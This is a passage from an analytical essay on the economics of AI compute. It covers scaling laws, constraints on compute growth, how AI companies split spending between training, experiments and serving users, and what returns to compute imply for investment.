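| 1.4-fold | 3.2 points | 8.6 points |

These figures are illustrative. Recipes would have to multiply effective compute 4.3-fold a year to supply half the gain, somewhat more than the 3.0-fold in Crox's comparison. At 3.0-fold, recipes supply 43% of the gain, and the pace falls to 9.8 points when compute growth slows to 2-fold. The right-hand column also assumes that recipe gains continue unchanged. If some recipes save more compute at larger scales, as transformers did, recipe gains would shrink too when compute growth slows.

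### Why compute growth may slow

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that building more compute would take longer as projects grew. Each step up in scale brings a slower kind of construction:

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
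| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Ten times the compute adds about a year to the overall lead time. Investors don't know what the returns will be, so they would rather expand in steps, releasing a product and seeing how it sells, than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. A longer lead time makes them wait longer before each new step. If the 2025 trend had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that the longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

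The argument applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing for another year or two by taking a larger share of it. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. And investors wouldn't have to wait for sales if benchmarks became a good guide to economic value.

The amount a company can pay is also limited. A system of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the kind behind the largest training runs of 2024, cost about $4–5 billion. A 2026 system with 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips costs roughly $22–28 billion. At that rate of increase, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which only very large AI revenues could support. If spending per system then stopped growing, compute per system would grow only as fast as prices fell, about 1.4-fold a year. The compute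 of training systems may grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and at the slower rate another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. Moderate growth in spending or lower profit margins for chipmakers would bring that date forward by several years.

Text may run short at about the same time. Mixture-of-experts models seem to need more of it than dense ones. When a model uses one thirty-second of its parameters for each token, the best number of tokens per active parameter is about six times that for a dense model. Meta found a ratio of about 40 best for its largest dense Llama 3 model, so a comparable sparse model would need about 240. At that ratio, C ≈ 6ND gives these amounts:

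| Pre-training compute | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch's estimate for all of GPT-6 Astra's training) | 190 trillion |
| 4×10²⁷ FLOP (possible with the largest 2026 systems) | 400 trillion |
| 5×10²⁸ FLOP (possible with a $140 billion system in 2028) | 1,400 trillion |

The largest training collections that developers disclosed in 2025 had 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, had roughly 240 trillion before filtering. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would be enough for the first row, but the last row would take 14 passes over 100 trillion. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, with R* at 15, those 14 passes would be equivalent to about 970 trillion fresh tokens, a loss of less than a third. But their experiments processed at most 900 billion tokens, and a large collection may already repeat the same ideas in different words, which would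 leave less to gain from further passes.

A shortage of text is therefore more likely to reduce the return on pre-training compute than to end it on a particular date. Developers can also turn to larger models, ensembles or reinforcement learning. None of these gives the same return as fresh text, so the old relation between compute and loss may not continue through 2028.

### Compute growth in 2026

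The leading companies show little sign of a slowdown so far. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, compared with 2.2-fold for OpenAI in the lead-time forecast. The capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is equivalent to growing 3.3-fold a year.

World supply is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so leading companies can outpace supply for a while. But if a group starts with a quarter of the supply and its use grows 4-fold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, it would need all of the supply after about three years. Unless chip production speeds up, growth in these companies'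 compute use has to slow by around 2028, even if they have the money to buy more.

The 2026 figures are therefore evidence against a slowdown having already begun, but much weaker evidence about whether one will come after 2028. Most of the chip factories and power plants that matter for 2029 take two to five years to build.

### From loss to useful work

Even a perfect forecast of compute would not show which skills will improve, because the established scaling laws predict only loss on a fixed mix of text. People often find mathematics harder than gossip, but a good model may predict a mathematics textbook more easily than a stranger's blog, because the blog's names and digressions are unpredictable. Average loss can therefore fall through improvements that have little to do with the work a developer wants. Developers also keep changing the mix of text to favour useful skills, which takes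 them outside the conditions in which the laws hold. Reinforcement learning has no equally accepted scaling law.

Loss and success on long tasks may be only loosely connected. Suppose a task has n steps, and the model has a small probability e of making a fatal mistake at each one. It finishes half the time when n is about 0.69/e, so halving e doubles its horizon, the length of task it can do half the time. If e were proportional to the reducible loss, ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.5, according to the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' equation. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies a factor of 2.8. The calculation omits real models' ability to notice and fix their mistakes, but a forecaster who relied on loss alone would have underestimated the horizon.

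Benchmark scores also differ from performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap may arise partly because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas work inside a company is messier.

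Epoch found something similar when it gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the capabilities index. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgment, asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

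This gap causes different problems for the two kinds of forecast. A forecaster who starts from a requirement has to say how much compute good judgment takes, and no scaling law provides that number. One who treats compute as a driver can extend a trend in benchmark scores, but has to assume that useful work will keep improving as the scores do.

### An observation that would separate the designs

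Both kinds of forecast predict slower progress if compute growth falls, so a slowdown in capability alone would not distinguish them. The better test is whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, algorithmic progress follows its own trend, while Whitfill and colleagues make it depend on the compute available for experiments.

Suppose that algorithms have been making training 3-fold more efficient each year, and that compute growth then falls from 4.3-fold to 2-fold a year. If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, the compute needed to reach a fixed score will keep falling by about two-thirds a year. If it depends on compute in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume, the yearly efficiency gain will drop to about 1.7-fold, and the compute needed will fall by only about 40% a year.

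Researchers could measure how quickly training recipes improve by training models with each year's best recipe to the same score and comparing the compute used. They would need to include large runs, since some improvements show up only at scale, and to count the compute used to prepare data and teacher models. Slower compute growth might slow these improvements, but increasing automation could hide that effect by speeding up research at the same time. Comparing a company that is short of chips with one that isn't would help if both had equally good AI assistance, although the first company could still borrow the other's published ideas.

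## What AI companies spend compute on, and what this means for investment

Forecasts of AI mostly track the compute used in training runs, but the final run that produces a model uses only a small part of the compute that companies pay for. The rest goes to research and to serving users. Investment decisions should depend on the return from each of these uses.

### Final runs, experiments and users

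Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brings the total for research compute to $2 billion.

Epoch then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released around that time cost about $500 million in total. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch's ranges for that run are 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2.25 per chip-hour would have cost about $390 million.

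Out of every dollar OpenAI spent on compute, about 7 cents went to final training runs, 26 cents to serving users and 67 cents to other research and development (R&D). These figures are rough. The underlying documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and the figures probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public:

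| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share depends largely on an uncertain estimate for one model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share is about 12%. The table shows spending rather than FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

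Anthropic's spending shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to its October 2026 filing to go public (S-1) (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that spending went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

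The ratio of compute spending to revenue varies widely from quarter to quarter. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion of compute spending and $11.6 billion of revenue for the second quarter, a ratio of 48%. Subtracting those figures from the half-year totals gives a ratio of about 71% for the first quarter. The ratio was 58% in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

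Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media. World chip sales are therefore a poor guide to how much compute goes into training the best models.

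### The $5.6 million model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The technical report gave a training cost of $5.576 million, and many readers took this as the price of building a leading model, although it covered only the final run and not the rest of development.

The figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, so the run lasted about two months. The technical report states that the figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

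If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of R&D compute as the final runs in the table, the compute for developing V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. This range is only illustrative, because nobody outside the company knows its actual share. The $5.6 million is still the right figure for a company that wants to repeat the run and already has the recipe, the data and access to chips, but it excludes the compute a company would need to find the recipe first.

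### Compute that buys better recipes

Compute is also used to run experiments. If OpenAI had spent its entire 2024 R&D compute budget on final training runs, those runs would have had about ten times as much compute. So if the experiments' only benefit was to make those runs more efficient, they would have needed to improve efficiency about tenfold to be worth the money.

Recipes have improved about 3-fold a year, which is well short of the gain from a tenfold larger training run. But a better recipe also helps every later model, and three years of such gains multiply to 27-fold. Experiments also reduce the risk that an expensive run fails. Researchers can do them on scattered chips, whereas a tenfold larger run needs a huge number of chips working together, so OpenAI couldn't simply have bought that run instead.

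This makes it harder to distinguish the cost reading from the lever reading. On the cost reading, a model's capability comes from the recipe, but the company found the recipe partly by using compute.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can do without experiments, for instance by thinking harder about each one. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. In a simple version with equal weights, research output is

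Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. A high σ means that more of one can make up for less of the other. With a σ of zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The table gives the effect of adding labour while compute stays the same:

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
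|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, or how well compute replaces labour, with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, so σ can be estimated from how far the laboratories shifted towards compute.

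In the paper's basic model, σ was about 2.6, so labour could largely replace compute. Its second model added the assumption that useful experiments are close in size to the largest current AI models. Such experiments get more expensive as AI models grow, even while each operation gets cheaper. Under that assumption, σ was near zero, so adding researchers without adding compute would achieve almost nothing.

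The data can't show which assumption is right, because they cover only four companies, whose staff and compute grew together. Transformers and Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning recipes give some support to the second assumption, since small tests would have been misleading about both. But researchers can find many other improvements through small experiments, so the true σ may well differ between kinds of research.

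Labour and compute are also getting harder to tell apart. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven R&D took about 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI R&D in one week of July 2026. When AI agents do research, some of the company's spending on compute is also spending on labour, and the company has to divide its chips between running the agents and running the experiments they propose.

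### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord made the best-known case for treating growing compute as a cost in *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025. He took Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 and defined accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind.

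Ord sees the same pattern in released models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each noticeably better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute. In most fields, people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources and would worry about a method that kept needing such increases. Ord admires the logistics of quadrupling infrastructure every year, but argues that most people should see it as a cost, not an achievement. He doesn't think better algorithms solve the problem. They cut the compute needed to about a third each year, but each further improvement still requires multiplying compute by as much as before.

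The 20th power somewhat overstates the problem because it comes from a fit with no floor on the loss. For the reducible loss, with κ at 0.178, the power is 1/κ, or about 5.6, which is still steep by the standards of computer science. His point about algorithms is right for most improvements, but the switch to transformers changed the slope.

Ord doesn't conclude that the investment is a mistake. When researchers discovered the scaling laws, training runs were tiny compared with what a large company could afford, so companies could scale up even a very inefficient method a long way. The potential payoff was also enormous, since a good enough system might replace more than half of all human labour. He adds that revenue could rise very quickly with quality even when quality rises slowly with compute, and revenue from each generation of models could then fund the next. If revenue rose more than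 in proportion to compute, one would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they can, which is roughly what the industry looks like.

He also mentions the prospect that AI systems become good enough to improve their own algorithms. A company that expects this might accept several years of poor returns to reach that point. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

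### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why value might rise faster than accuracy. Mistakes add up over a long task, so a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can finish tasks about ten times as long as one that does so 99% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a test with short questions.

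To measure this, researchers gave models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words, each with a number attached, and had to keep a running total as new words came in. Small models did the first step almost perfectly, but larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the input made new ones more likely. Training models to reason before answering fixed that problem, but making them larger did not.

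This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a flattening accuracy curve that progress has stopped being useful, but a weaker one to Ord, because compounding doesn't make the compute cheaper. With the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues measured, a horizon ten times as long takes about 170 times the compute. The investment therefore has increasing returns only if longer tasks are worth much more than shorter ones.

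### When returns to compute increase

Suppose that the value of a model, V, grows as the reducible loss to the power −p. The reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178), so

V ∝ C^(0.178p).

Doubling compute more than doubles the value if the exponent is above 1, which requires p to be more than 1/0.178, or about 5.6. In other words, because halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, a model with half the reducible loss has to be worth more than 49 times as much.

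The threshold depends on the fitted constants in the scaling equation. It is 5.3 if both exponents in the corrected equation are one standard error higher, 5.9 if both are one standard error lower, and 6.5 with the original unrounded constants.

If a model's time horizon grows as C^0.45, doubling it takes about 4.7 times the compute (2^(1/0.45)). The condition for increasing returns is then that a model with twice the horizon is worth more than 4.7 times as much. This seems unlikely to hold for every doubling, but it could hold around certain thresholds. For example, a model that can finish a project may be worth far more than one that gets halfway and leaves a person to work out what went wrong.

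Nobody has measured p directly, but revenue gives a rough idea of it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year.

If better models caused all of this growth, then

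p = ln(revenue growth)/(0.178 × ln(compute growth)).

The table uses 4.3-fold yearly growth for training compute alone, and 10.7-fold for effective compute, which includes better recipes.

| Period | Revenue growth per year | p, if training compute gets all the credit | p, if recipes share the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 4-fold | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 2026, to August | 6.5-fold | 7.2 | 4.4 |

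Only one of the six values is above 5.6, and it requires giving recipes no credit and assuming that training compute kept growing at its long-run rate in 2026.

The values in the table may be too high. Businesses were still finding out what existing models could do, so revenue would have grown somewhat even if the models had not improved. Ord also suspects that revenue pays for compute, rather than compute producing revenue, which would make the values too high as well. But they could also be too low, because revenue leaves out any benefit customers get beyond the price they pay, and competition may keep that price low.

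Other evidence is mixed. The Information reported in October 2026 that better models were gaining less extra usage than before, which would mean p is falling. But usage may understate a better model's value, because the model may finish a job in fewer attempts or sell at a higher price. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that models no more than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so customers move to better models when they can.

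Buyers are less sure that the models pay for themselves. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

### How much to build

An investment can be profitable without increasing returns. If the exponent m = 0.178p is below 1, and a firm pays a constant price for compute and keeps all the value it creates, it should keep adding compute until its compute bill equals m times that value. With p between 2.6 and 4.4, the most profitable amount to spend is 46% to 78% of the value, and the firm keeps the rest. Beyond that point, more compute would cost more than the value it adds.

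If m is above 1, there is no best amount. Once the value exceeds the cost, each further doubling increases the profit, so the firm should keep doubling until it runs out of money, chips or customers. When p is near 5.6, a small error in its estimate can therefore change the advice from building a large but finite data center to building as many as anyone will finance.

The two readings differ mainly on how far the power law can be trusted. On the lever reading, m stays about the same as a company grows, because the company will always find a productive use for more chips. On the cost reading, m depends on having enough good text, tasks and methods, and can drop sharply when one of these runs short. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, unlimited compute on a fixed collection of text helped about as much as having five times as much text. A company with a fixed supply of text should stop buying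 chips for pre-training long before the point the formula gives, unless it finds more data or a better training method.

It seems reasonable to treat training compute as an independent cause of capability when planning a year or two ahead, and as a cost of producing a model when making longer commitments. Companies usually know what data and methods they will have next year, but they can't know what they will have when a data center opens in 2030, and the contract for it may run for decades.

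### Leading or following

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, which gives companies a reason to wait. Suppose that each year better training recipes cut the compute needed 3-fold and the price of compute falls 1.4-fold. Matching the result of a $500 million run would then cost about $120 million in a year and $28 million in two. A company that waits can also skip many of the experiments, because it knows what worked for others. Final runs take a small share of R&D compute, so skipping experiments could save more than the cheaper run does.

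Denain and Wu looked for signs of this at three companies. A follower should put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs, and MiniMax had the highest share of the three. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a form of distillation and a cheap way to follow. But Z.ai, which was also behind the leaders, had a share close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

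The leader's advantage doesn't last long either. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year, and concludes that a company would struggle to keep its market position if its models stopped improving.

The argument for leading is that customers pay mostly for the newest models. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, though this partly reflects how often it releases models. If Anthropic had offered only older models, many customers would presumably have kept using Claude if there had been nothing better, but some would have gone to a rival that had a better model.

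A company that follows the leading AI developers saves less on running models than on training them. *How Amazon, Google, Broadcom, and Anthropic Are Rewriting the Rules* cites estimates from researchers at MIT FutureTech that the price per token falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models rises 3- to 18-fold because they use many more tokens. To match the latest agents on long tasks, a follower needs a lot of inference compute as well as knowledge of how to train them.

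If compute is an independent cause of capability, a company leads mostly by having more chips, and one with a smaller budget can expect to catch up only by waiting. If compute is instead a cost of producing the model, a follower may do well by copying recipes and specialising in data that others don't have. Leading and following can both work, but they suit different companies. Followers save money only if another company leads, and the leader needs to earn back the cost of its experiments in the months before others catch up.

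### Chips, data and researchers

A company dividing money between chips, data and research can value better data or a better method by the extra training spending needed to match it. If the improvement makes training g times as efficient, a run with budget B does as well as one that would otherwise have cost gB, so the improvement is worth (g − 1)B for that run alone.

A 20% gain in efficiency is worth about $100 million to a company with a $500 million training run. The same gain is worth about $6 million to MiniMax, whose final training runs cost about $32 million in total. A company that buys more chips should therefore also be willing to pay more for data and researchers.

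Chips and the other inputs make each other more valuable. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the lever reading that the other inputs hardly matter given enough chips, or from the cost reading that chips are secondary. For example, Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from six years of better data would be worth $5.5 billion to the company with the $500 million run, if it held at that scale, but only $11 million to one with a $1 million run.

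The elasticity σ also affects the split. If σ is high, labour can easily replace experiments, so a company short of chips can make up for the shortage by hiring more researchers. If σ is near zero, it can't, and the new researchers would spend their time waiting for compute.

### Chips that can do something else

An investor doesn't have to commit permanently to either reading, because the same chips can usually train models, run experiments or serve users. Suppose $10 billion of chips produces a model worth $20 billion if training succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investment breaks even when the chance of success is 50%. If the company can earn $7 billion from other uses of the chips after a failure, the break-even chance falls to 23%.

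Companies do move compute around like this. *Anthropic is Winning* reports that Anthropic holds daily meetings to divide its compute between customers and research. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign work to different kinds of chips from different suppliers. Companies also rent compute to each other. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year and reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google.

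The fallback was valuable in the spring of 2026, when rental prices for chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. It may be worth much less when companies need it most. If a general data shortage made extra training useless, every laboratory would try to use its spare chips to serve models or rent them out at the same time, and the price would fall. Demand from users also depends partly on training, since people pay for better models. And a company that switches chips from training to serving has usually paid for very fast connections between them that large training runs need but most serving doesn't.

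### Spending in 2026

Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October 2026. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is not a yearly figure. Epoch AI estimates that global capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

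GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, implies that this is far too little. It puts the optimal level of worldwide investment in AI at about $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. In the model, investment buys compute and better algorithms, these automate a growing share of all tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The optimum is so high because full automation would be worth many times today's economy, which justifies giving up a lot now to get it a few years sooner.

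In GATE, enough effective compute eventually automates everything, which makes the model close to a pure form of the lever reading. Anyone who doubts that compute will do this has no reason to accept the $25 trillion figure. That figure is also the optimal spending for the whole economy, whereas a company gets only what customers pay it. If several companies can automate the same work, competition will pass most of the benefit to users. Actual spending is about 4% of GATE's optimum. This may be because investors doubt the model, because they couldn't keep enough of the gains, or because nobody could build so much so quickly.

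Axios reported in September 2026 that revenue was lagging behind spending. This is less worrying than it sounds, because data centers take a year or more to build. Suppose every dollar of investment brings in two dollars a year later, and investment triples every year. Revenue in any year is then only two-thirds of that year's investment, even though every project doubles its money. The comparison becomes informative once investment slows down, because if revenue doesn't catch up then, the projects were bad investments.

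Anthropic's compute bill grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew 45%, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz calls this disappointing for Anthropic, though growth at that rate would multiply revenue about 4.4-fold in a year. The compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the previous quarter to nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

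The company has also committed to spend $542–567 billion on compute and infrastructure, by Forlini's count. Some of these commitments last 20 years, and the total equals about 14 years of compute spending at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The difference may come partly from $125 billion of leases for data centers that Anthropic plans to run more directly.

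Hutcheson, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Suppliers are also helping with the financing, and Broadcom alone is offering up to $42 billion. But borrowing doesn't make the compute contracts any easier to get out of, and Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.
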